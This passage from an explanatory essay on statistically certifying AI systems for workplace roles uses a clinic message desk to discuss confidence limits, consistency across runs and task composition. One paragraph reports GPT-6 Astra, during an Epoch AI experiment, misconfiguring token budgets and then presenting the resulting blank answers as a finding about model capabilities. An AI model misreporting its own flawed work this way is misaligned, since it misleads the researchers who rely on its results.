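The certificate should report only the frozen system's results. The clinic should then measure the ceiling separately by giving the same model every reasonable advantage, such as the full patient record, more time to reason, better instructions and permission to ask follow-up questions. The message desk's results might look like this, with invented figures for the ceiling.

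| Kind of message | Deployed system | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Administrative questions | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0.1 points |
| Refill requests | 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |
| Explanations of laboratory results | 97% | 97.6% | 0.6 points |
| Urgent symptom reports | 80% | 96% | 16 points |

The 16-point gap for urgent reports suggests that the model can already handle most of the ones it gets wrong and that something is missing from the setup. At the ceiling, it would make 20 errors a year on these reports instead of 100. Without the last two columns, the clinic might conclude that the model is bad at emergencies and wait for a better one. The small gap for laboratory results suggests that better instructions won't help much there. But the ceiling is only the best result the clinic found, and fine-tuning might raise it.

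To find out what the deployed system is missing, the clinic can add the advantages one at a time. If none closes the gap alone, some may work only in combination, so the clinic can start from the best setup and remove them one at a time. The system may need to see that a patient has heart disease or to ask one question before it answers, and either would be practical. If it needs ten minutes of reasoning per message, the clinic must decide whether patients with chest pain can wait that long.

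The clinic should test the improved system on new messages, because the best score from many attempts is usually partly due to luck. Suppose the clinic tries 20 setups on 100 messages, and each is really right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the best would still score about 87%. Until the improved system passes that test, the certificate should be based on the 80%, and the urgent reports should go to the nurse.

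## How many test cases a certificate needs

Suppose the clinic's improved system handles its first 50 new urgent reports correctly. The nurse mishandles 5% of urgent reports, so she would handle 50 in a row correctly about 8% of the time. The result therefore doesn't yet show that the system is as good as she is.

### What a clean test rules out

If a system fails on a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which so clean a test would happen only 5% of the time:

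(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all n test cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, provided n is more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has seen none in 100 operations can rule out a risk much above 3% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out a risk of 2%.

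| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Nine more clean reports would bring the system's limit to 5%, the same as the nurse's. The refill certificate allows only 1 unsafe renewal in 1,000, so the clinic would need 2,995 clean cases to support it, nearly every refill request it receives in a year. The 250 prescriptions that Utah reviews in each group of drugs could support a limit no lower than 1.2%, even if every one were right.

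A system that fails on 1% or more of cases has at most a 5% chance of getting through 299 test cases without a failure. This doesn't mean that a system that passes all 299 has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 1%. Some statisticians use 2.5% instead of 5%, as in the University of York's teaching note *single event*, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. Under that convention, a 1% limit requires 368 cases without a failure, so a contract between clinic and vendor should state which convention applies.

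The cases also have to be independent. If the 299 refill requests come from 30 patients, about ten each, the clinic has sampled only 30 patients, and the true limit is much higher than 1%.

### Allowing some failures

When the system fails on k of the n cases, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. The clinic finds it by solving the binomial formula for p, which any statistics package will do:

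sum from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. Aidoc's scan-reading software missed 1 of 140 spleen injuries, or 0.7%, but the upper limit on its miss rate is 3.3%. It missed 9 of 150 obstructing kidney stones, for which the upper limit is about 10%.

A clinic that wants to support a 1% limit can decide in advance to tolerate a few failures and test more cases.

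| Failures allowed | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 0.5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest cases, but it rejects most systems that deserve to pass. A system with half the permitted failure rate would fail it 78% of the time. Vendors will reasonably object to this.

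Small differences take a very large number of test cases to establish. At its ceiling, the clinic's system handled 96% of urgent reports, compared with the nurse's 95%. The clinic would need about 2,700 urgent reports, more than five years' worth, for an 80% chance of showing that a system that fails on 4% of reports has a failure rate below 5%. It could pool its results with those of other clinics that run the same version, if their patients and setups are similar enough. Otherwise it has to decide without knowing whether the system or the nurse is better.

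### Twenty tasks, twenty tests

Certifying each task separately multiplies these numbers. If the clinic divides the desk's work into 20 tasks and wants a 1% limit on each, it needs 20 × 299 = 5,980 clean cases.

Suppose the system's true failure rate is exactly 1% on all twenty. Each task then has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The clinic can bring that chance back to 5% by dividing the 5% equally among the tasks, which holds each test to 0.25%. Each task then needs 597 clean cases, and the role needs 11,940, which is more than the number of messages the desk receives in a year.

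Cancer researchers face the same choice in basket trials, which give one drug to patients with several kinds of cancer that share a mutation. The review *Basket trials in oncology* distinguishes the chance of wrongly advancing the drug for a particular kind of cancer from the chance of doing so for at least one kind. A patient who wants a refill only has reason to care about the refill test, so the uncorrected 5% describes her risk correctly. The manager who signs twenty certificates should expect some of the borderline tasks to have passed by luck.

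Correcting for this also makes the system more likely to fail the test on tasks it does well. If its true failure rate on a task is 0.1%, it has a 74% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure, but only a 55% chance of completing 597. The clinic might reasonably require 597 cases for tasks where a mistake could kill someone and 299 for the others.

Repeated attempts at one task cause the same problem. A vendor whose product is exactly at the limit and who submits a slightly different version every month has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The certificate should therefore record how many earlier versions failed.

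### What a pooled test misses

The clinic could save most of this effort by drawing 300 messages at random from the whole desk and testing them together. Suppose, though, that 0.5% of messages belong to a failure pocket in which the system fails half the time, and that it never fails elsewhere. Each message drawn has a 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.25% chance of exposing the problem. The chance that the whole test passes without a failure is

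(1 − 0.0025)³⁰⁰ = 47%

In 22% of such tests, the sample wouldn't contain a single message from the pocket.

A certificate that put the failure rate below 1% would be correct, because the overall rate is 0.25%, but about 25 patients a year would receive a wrong reply, all of them from the same small group. To have a 95% chance of seeing one of these failures, the clinic would need to test 1,197 random messages, and one failure would hardly reveal a pattern. If the clinic already knew what the pocket's messages looked like, it would need only five of them, because a system that fails half the time gets all five right only 3% of the time. Methods for finding pockets are therefore worth using even when they produce many false leads.

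Pooled results also describe the largest groups best. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* describes a basket trial called SUMMIT, whose groups ranged from 4 to 26 patients. If the drug works differently in different cancers, a combined response rate from such a trial is weak evidence of how well it works in the group of four.

### Testing more of the rare messages

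A random sample of 1,000 messages at the clinic would include only about 50 urgent reports. The clinic can instead take 250 messages of each kind from its records, then weight each kind's failure rate by its share of real traffic, as in the system's 98% average.

At the original system's error rates, this cuts the standard error (the typical gap between estimate and truth due to chance) for urgent reports from 5.7 percentage points to 2.5. The standard error of the overall rate also falls, from 0.42 points to 0.36, because the clinic has taken cases away from administrative questions, where nearly every reply is right and another test adds little.

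The weights have to match what patients send. Software engineers call this mix of demands the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this profile to estimate how reliable a language model will be for a particular user. If urgent reports double in winter, the clinic can change the weights and recalculate the overall rate from the same test.

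Reports appear as urgent in the clinic's records only if somebody recognised them as urgent, so a sample drawn from those records will contain too few patients who played down their symptoms. The clinic could add messages from patients who went to an emergency department within a few days of writing, however staff labelled the messages at the time.

### Borrowing evidence from similar tasks

A system that renews prescriptions for blood pressure tablets well will probably do fairly well with cholesterol tablets, so it seems wasteful to ignore the results from the first task when testing the second.

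Bayesian hierarchical models let a tester use such similarities. Such a model treats each task's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimates from the results how widely the rates vary. It pulls each task's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the tasks gave similar results or when the task has few cases. The AI Security Institute (AISI) developed HiBayES, a package of these models, because ordinary statistics often work badly on small test sets with several levels. In *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on a benchmark for agents.

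As a crude example of the risk, suppose the clinic counts its good results on blood pressure tablets as 200 clean cases towards the test of antidepressants. It then needs only 99 new cases to reach 299, which cuts the testing by two-thirds but assumes that the good results carry over to antidepressants. If antidepressants are harder and the system fails on exactly 1% of them, it will pass 37% of the time, compared with 5% if all 299 cases were new.

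Real models estimate how similar the groups are before borrowing between them, but with little data the estimate is often poor. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated trials of a drug in five groups of 13 patients each. They set each method to wrongly approve the drug 10% of the time when it worked in no group. When the drug worked in one group, a standard hierarchical model wrongly approved it for the others about 16.9% of the time. When it worked in two, three or four groups, that rate ranged from 21.6% to 42.1%.

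A system with uneven competence is like a drug that works for most groups in a trial but fails in one. Good results on other tasks raise the estimate for the task it fails, which is the one the clinic should forbid.

Borrowing can still help. When Daniells and colleagues drew the true response rates at random, the hierarchical model reached the right decision in all five groups 63% of the time, compared with 58% for separate analyses. They also designed a cautious version that stops borrowing from groups whose results differ. In the main simulations, its false approval rate stayed at or near 10%, but it was only slightly better than separate analysis at detecting a drug that worked. Safe borrowing therefore seems to reduce the number of test cases only slightly, and the large reductions come from borrowing that could hide poor performance on a task.

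An agent can be much better at one task than at a similar one. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on customer service and office support, where the agent talks to a simulated user and updates records under a company's rules. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.6% of retail tasks and 8.3% of car insurance tasks, though a manager could easily have treated these as two versions of the same job. The clinic can use evidence from similar tasks to decide what to test first, but any task that could seriously harm a patient should pass on its own test cases.

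The starting assumptions of a Bayesian analysis also affect the answer when the system hasn't failed any cases. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice. After 250 clean cases, one common choice gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate, and another gives about 0.8%. They recommend stating one's prior beliefs openly, and a clinic that does so at least lets others challenge its assumptions.

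### Stopping a test early

A system that fails on one case in ten doesn't need 299 cases to show it. In the sequential test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, the tester compares two possibilities after every case. Suppose the clinic would be happy with a failure rate of 0.1% and wants to refuse one of 1%. It keeps a running ratio of how likely the results so far would be under each:

ratio = (chance of these results at 1%) / (chance of these results at 0.1%)

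Each correct reply multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, which lowers it slightly, and each failure multiplies it by 10. The clinic approves the system if the ratio falls below 0.056 and refuses it if the ratio rises above 9.5. Those boundaries keep the chance of approving a system that fails 1% of the time at about 5%, and the chance of refusing one that fails 0.1% of the time at about 10%.

A system with no failures passes after 320 cases, slightly more than in the fixed test. Each failure adds about 254 cases to that total, so a system can still pass after one unlucky reply. But it is rejected if it fails one of the first six cases or two of roughly the first 260. A system that fails on 10% of cases would usually be rejected after about 20.

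*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a related Bayesian method for language models, which stops testing items on which a model behaves consistently and focuses testing on items and groups where results vary. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends testing until the interval around the estimate is as narrow as the tester specified beforehand.

The rule for when to stop testing has to be set before anyone sees the results. Suppose a vendor's system has a true failure rate of 1%, and the vendor keeps testing until the system handles 299 cases in a row correctly, then reports only those. The vendor has about an 81% chance of finding such a run within 3,000 cases.

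### Right once or right every time

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so one correct reply to a test message doesn't show that the system would get it right again. Suppose two systems both average 90%, but the first has a 90% chance of answering each message correctly, while the second is right every time on 90% of messages and wrong every time on the rest. If the clinic runs each message ten times, the first system will get all ten attempts right on about 35% of messages, and the second on 90%.

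Researchers write the chance of success on all k attempts as pass^k. For one task with a success rate of ρ, it is ρᵏ, and a benchmark averages this over tasks. A tester who has seen c successes in n runs can estimate it for that task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 5, the estimated chance that all five runs succeed is 55%. Raising 90% to the fifth power gives 59%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this second method gives estimates that are too high on average.

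Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. A run counted as a success only if the agent left every record in the right state, with no unwanted changes.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same success rate on a single attempt, but GPT-6 Astra completed nearly half the tasks on every attempt, while Kimi-K3 did so for fewer than a fifth. GPT-6 Astra is much easier to certify task by task because its failures were more concentrated in the same tasks, which a deployer can find and exclude. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so a vendor who could choose which run to demonstrate could make it look excellent.

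Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but more capable models haven't reliably been more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models, released over about two years up to mid-2026, five times on each task. Their overall measure of reliability, which also covers rewording and confidence, improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five.

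Agents can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts analytical tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, divert or stop. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the errors recurred from run to run. Repeating such a task and taking a majority vote would mostly reproduce the error.

At the message desk, each message arrives once, so the single-attempt rate predicts the number of wrong replies. Consistency matters more to a patient who renews the same tablet every three months and needs four correct decisions a year. It also matters when a patient complains, because a nurse who reruns the message and gets a perfect reply may conclude that the patient misread the original reply.

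Running the same cases repeatedly doesn't replace testing new ones. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent made 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3 because the agent had faced only 20 different tasks. More attempts at those tasks would barely have reduced the error, whereas one attempt at each of 400 different tasks would have brought it down to about 2.5. A clinic with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on different messages and run a smaller set repeatedly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes would have serious consequences.

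### Failures too rare to test for

Some errors are so harmful that a rate of 1 in 1,000 is far too high. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, engineers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

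Fixing each bug as it appears doesn't get around this, because the common bugs show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculated that, for someone who starts with no opinion about the software, a period without failure gives an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. After 2,995 clean refills, the clinic could therefore give only even odds that the next 2,995 would be clean too.

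A good history helps less than one might hope. If a vendor's last ten updates all met the required standard, and the clinic had no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next one a chance of

(10 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 92%

This assumes that the updates are comparable, which the vendor may not know either.

A message desk, unlike an aircraft, can be tested much faster than it runs in use. Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems like this. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test could in theory meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 1.3 years of testing. The clinic's system gets about one message an hour, and a computer could send it millions of simulated ones. But somebody has to decide whether each reply is right. To support a limit of one in a million, the clinic needs about 3 million clean cases, which would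 take one clinician 25 years to check at a minute each.

The clinic could have another AI model check the replies. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulations practical, and Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the doubt had shifted to whether the method for judging answers was reliable. They also rejected the claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone has the resources to collect.

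Few jobs require a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and people don't meet that standard either. For other jobs, an employer can make the worst error impossible instead of testing for it. For example, if a clinic's software connection can't send a lithium prescription to the pharmacy, the clinic doesn't need 3 million test cases to show that the AI system won't send one.

### Errors in the answer key

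The calculations so far assume that the clinic knows which replies were wrong. If the pharmacist who grades the test notices only two-thirds of the errors, finding none in 299 cases supports a limit of 1.5%, and the clinic needs 448 cases to support 1%. More cases can make up for missed errors only if the pharmacist misses them at random. If she shares the system's mistaken belief about a drug, she will approve every wrong reply about it, however many she reads.

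Mistakes in the other direction make a good system look bad. If the answer key is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect system will appear to fail on 1% and will pass the 299-case test only 5% of the time. Real answer keys can be much worse. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. On the 26 sound tasks, the models' accuracy rose considerably. Their confidence also matched their results better, because the faulty key had made them look overconfident when they were right.

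Sometimes there is no single answer key. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) deals with software whose measured agreement with pathologists depends on which pathologists supplied the labels and the conditions they worked under. If a hospital compares two products that were tested against different panels, the difference in their scores may come from the panels rather than the products.

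Some AI graders give higher scores to longer answers or to answers with particular keywords, so AISI advises testing a grader on the task at hand before relying on it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers corrections for small samples and warns against calculating intervals from a grader's raw scores. If those scores are biased, a narrow interval gives the clinic false confidence.

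A vendor that disputes a failure will sometimes be right, but if the clinic rechecks only the failures, every correction favours the system. At 299 cases, overturning one failure can change the decision from refusal to certification. The clinic should have a second pharmacist, who doesn't know the first one's verdicts, grade all the failures together with a random sample of the passes.

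## Do good results on tasks add up to a good role?

Suppose the system passes its tests on administrative questions, refill requests and laboratory results, and the second pharmacist agrees with the grades. The clinic now has good evidence about those three tasks. It can conclude from this that the system can run the rest of the message desk, apart from emergencies, only if those tasks make up all of the desk's other work.

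### What a list of tasks leaves out

Researchers who break jobs into tasks usually start with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 19,281 tasks across nearly 900 occupations. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that many of these tasks contain several kinds of work. For example, a tax preparer's task of preparing returns for individuals or small businesses includes gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the return for submission. The researchers used a language model to split every task this way, which produced 99,157 subtasks, each with a share of the task's time.

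Models from three AI companies then rated how much of each subtask AI could do, and the researchers averaged the ratings, weighted by time. That is reasonable for studying the labour market, but such an average could badly mislead a deployer. Suppose AI could do everything on a tax return except authorise it, which takes 2% of the time. The system would score 98%, but the client could not file the return without the authorisation.

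Dominski and colleagues also rated each task as a whole, which made the work look harder and gave lower scores than rating it in pieces. But the scores from the pieces matched workers' actual use of AI slightly better, so the lower scores weren't necessarily more accurate.

Even if the clinic divides the message desk's work into very small tasks, the list will probably omit some of what a good receptionist does. For example, sixty messages may be waiting on Monday morning, and somebody has to decide which to open first. Or suppose the desk tells a patient on Friday that her antibiotic is ready, and on Monday she asks which cream to use for a rash. Each reply could be correct by itself while the desk misses an allergic reaction, because nobody connected her question to Friday's message.

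A system can handle a request correctly and miss the problem behind it. When a patient asks to move her blood test for the third time, a system that finds her a new slot has done the task perfectly. But she may be afraid of needles or unable to pay, and the test may never happen. Utah's medical board objected on similar grounds to treating prescription renewals as clerical work.

The clinic can add some of this to its list. Someone can describe and test a task like "Put the waiting messages in order of urgency", but "Notice anything that matters" is either not a task of that kind or so broad that certifying it would amount to certifying the role. Prunty and colleagues think a deployed system is very likely to meet combinations of demands that no test included, and a longer list doesn't solve that.

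### Ten steps at 98%

Even with a complete list, many jobs require several steps to go right in a row. If a job has n steps, each goes wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole job is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a job has ten steps, each done correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A deployer who certified every step at 98% could still see almost one job in five fail.

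That figure assumes that nobody catches an error and that errors in different steps are independent. Other assumptions give very different results for the same ten steps.

| Assumption | Jobs done right |
|---|---:|
| Independent errors, no checking | 82% |
| A check after each step repairs 80% of errors | 96% |
| The same check also spoils 1% of correct steps | 87% |
| One check at the end repairs 80% of failed jobs | 96% |
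| All errors have one shared cause | 98% |
| No job ever contains more than one error | 80% |

If a check repairs a share c of the errors at each step, the formula becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With c at 80%, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the whole job succeeds 96% of the time. But a reviewer who is too eager to make changes can lose most of that gain by introducing errors into correct steps, which outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1.

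One check at the end is about as effective as ten along the way and takes much less work, provided the reviewer can still trace and undo any error. If the system sent a prescription to the pharmacy at step six, the patient may have taken the tablets before the final check.

Some errors are also easy to notice. If every failure is visible and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, each step goes wrong 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, and the ten-step job succeeds 99.6% of the time. Programmers often get this sort of warning because a broken program may not run, whereas a wrong explanation of a laboratory result looks much like a right one.

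Errors with a shared cause make the success rate for the whole job look better, but they leave a group of patients whom the usual checks can't protect. Suppose 1% of patients have an outdated medication list, so that every step goes wrong for them, and the remaining errors are independent. Each step is still right 98% of the time overall, but the whole job now succeeds 89% of the time because many of the errors fall on the same few patients. A check that catches 80% of the other errors would raise this to 97%. But if the reviewer reads the same outdated list, the check won't help those patients, and they will make up about a third of the remaining failures.

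Testing each step separately also can't show whether the system notices that an earlier step went wrong, because testers normally start each step with correct inputs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes GPT-6 Astra running a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. An experienced researcher would probably have taken so many blank answers as a sign that the setup was broken.

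### The weakest step

Economists have a model for work in which one bad step can ruin the rest. Michael Kremer published it in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an O-ring model, the value of the output depends on the quality of every task multiplied together:

output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the value of the output if every task is perfect, and each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. The formula uses the same chained arithmetic as before, with quality in place of the chance of success.

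Suppose a system does nine tasks at 99% and one at 80%. The product of the ten success rates is 73%. Making the nine good tasks perfect raises it to 80%, while raising the weak task to 99% brings it to 90%. A vendor can therefore announce improvements to nine of the ten tasks and still raise the product less than half as much as a rival that improved only the weak one.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. They add that a worker has limited time, so when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Whether to automate one task therefore depends on which others the machine is doing, and comparing the machine with the worker one task at a time can give the wrong answer.

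In an invented example, a pharmacist does each of the three steps of a medication review with 95% accuracy, for a product of 85.7%. A system can do two of the steps with 94% accuracy. If she spends the time she saves on the third step and raises its accuracy to 99%, the product is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.99 = 87.5%, so the review improves even though the system is slightly worse than she is at both of its steps. If the clinic fills her spare time with other work and the third step stays at 95%, the product falls to 83.9%. A rule that a system must beat the staff on every task would reject the system in both cases.

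Gans and Goldfarb also argue that adding up the tasks AI can do overstates how many workers it will displace when those tasks depend on one another. Labour data offer some support for this. Dominski and colleagues found that, between 2023 and 2026, occupations whose exposure to AI rose more did not lose employment relative to the rest, although the number of workers under 30 in them fell. Workers may have moved to the remaining tasks, but slow adoption could also explain the result, and the researchers don't claim that AI caused the changes.

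An O-ring model fits the message desk as a whole poorly because the desk's 10,000 messages are separate short jobs. A wrong reply about opening hours doesn't reduce the value of someone else's correct refill. The multiplication does apply within one patient's care, where a rash on Monday depends on the antibiotic from Friday. It would apply much more to a nurse who coordinates cancer treatment over six months.

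### Evaluations from single tasks to whole projects

Whether a system that does well on individual tasks will also do well in the whole role is partly an empirical question, and evaluations now test quite different amounts of work at once.

METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is likely to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task must be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as 1,000 one-hour tasks, but debugging a complex system may be one long task if each repair reveals another problem. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks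 with checkable answers.

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and the average task takes an expert seven hours. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

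In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects, including game development, architecture and video production. They bought samples of finished work from freelancers, gave the agents the original briefs and files, and had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work. The 240 projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5.

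Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of its own work, such as graphic design and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November.

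| Evaluation | Unit of work | Standard for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | Self-contained task, mostly in software | Mostly an automatic check | 50% on tasks of up to 27 hours |
| GDPval, 2025 | One professional deliverable | At least as good as an expert's | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index, 2025 | A whole freelance project | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | 2.5% |
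| Epoch AI, October 2026 | A task from an employee's job | Every standard an employee's work must meet | 65% of the standards; no task acceptable without revision |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | A task from an employee's job | Epoch's standard for employees | No model met it |

The best result was nearly half on GDPval, which tests separate deliverables, but one in forty on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whole projects. Both results are from 2025 models, and today's models would surely do much better, but the results are still worth comparing because the two tests came out within weeks of each other.

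Multiplying the success rate for one task across the length of a project doesn't show that projects failed because they had more steps, since the result depends on which average length is used. The mean freelance project is about as long as four GDPval tasks, and 0.476 to the fourth power is 5%, not far from the observed 2.5%. But the median project is only 1.6 times as long as a GDPval task, which would give a success rate of about 30%.

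### Difficulty, scoring and composition

A system can do each part of a project well but fail at the whole because it can't put the parts together. A project can also fail because one part was too hard for the system, or because its graders were stricter than those who graded the parts. A deployer who sees only the project's lower score can't tell which of these happened.

Much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably exists because the Index's projects are harder. Mazeika and colleagues chose projects well beyond the writing and software work that models already did fairly well. The kinds of failure also suggest that difficulty matters. Scale AI, which helped to build the index, found that 45.6% of failed submissions were below professional standard, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing source files or empty folders. An agent that can't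 produce decent animation would also fail a test of animation alone. The best agent succeeded mostly on cheaper projects, earning $1,720 out of about $144,000, or 1.2% of the money for 2.5% of the projects.

The same work can get very different results depending on how it is scored. In Hong and colleagues' October test, the leading models met 65% of the standards on average, but all of that work would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it. If a task had ten standards and a system met each independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

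Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, used a similar all-or-nothing rule when it tested models on 322 jobs that clients had already paid people to do. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that each job had 5 to 20 criteria, and a job counted as complete only if it passed every critical and important one. If a system had a 95% chance of passing each of these required criteria, independently of the others, it would complete 77% of jobs with five of them and 36% of jobs with twenty. Some of that decline would reflect the demands of longer jobs, but some might only show that one freelancer wrote more detailed criteria than another.

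There is a good reason for the stricter scoring, though. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists and found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards in ways a client would care about, especially in design. METR likewise found that agents' performance dropped substantially when graders judged software work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

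METR's data also suggest that models don't fail more often on longer tasks just because there are more steps to get wrong. A chain of 27 one-hour steps, each right 97.5% of the time, would succeed half the time, which could account for a 27-hour horizon. But the model would then succeed on about half of its attempts at any task of that length. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied from attempt to attempt only on the rest.

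Tasks don't get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were harder. If a half-hour task were a chain of ten 3-minute tasks, it should be much harder than one of them.

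Systems probably fail more often on longer tasks because those tasks are more likely to include something the system can't do, rather than simply because they give it more chances to make a mistake. If so, a deployer may be able to find the difficult part and give it to a person.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain. An earlier set of tasks from METR (2026) had only 31 that took 8 hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the growth rate of the time horizons barely depends on how uncertainty about people's completion times is handled, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

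The tasks that AI systems can complete seem to be much shorter in real workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a critic of the forecasts, and the ratios compare extrapolations with company records of quite different work, so they shouldn't be taken as a measure of how badly tasks combine. Still, shorter horizons in the workplace are what one would expect if real work demands more than its separate parts.

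Part of that extra demand is context. Patwardhan and colleagues put everything a model needs into GDPval's prompts, and performance fell when they supplied less. The professional who wrote each prompt had already worked out what the client wanted, which files mattered and what the finished work should contain. GDPval therefore measures how well a model does after a person has done some of the role. METR's tasks are similar. They are meant to be fair to someone who has never seen the project, whereas an experienced employee knows things about it that no instructions mention.

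Together, these evaluations give a deployer good reason not to assume a system will do well in a role because it does well on the role's tasks. They are much weaker evidence of how much performance drops when the tasks are combined, because none tested both the separate tasks and the combined role on the same work.

A clinic could do that itself. Suppose handling a refill takes four steps: understanding the request, finding the right record, checking recent tests and making the decision. The system does these correctly 99%, 98%, 99% and 97% of the time when it starts each step with the right information. If the errors are independent, it should handle

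0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 93%

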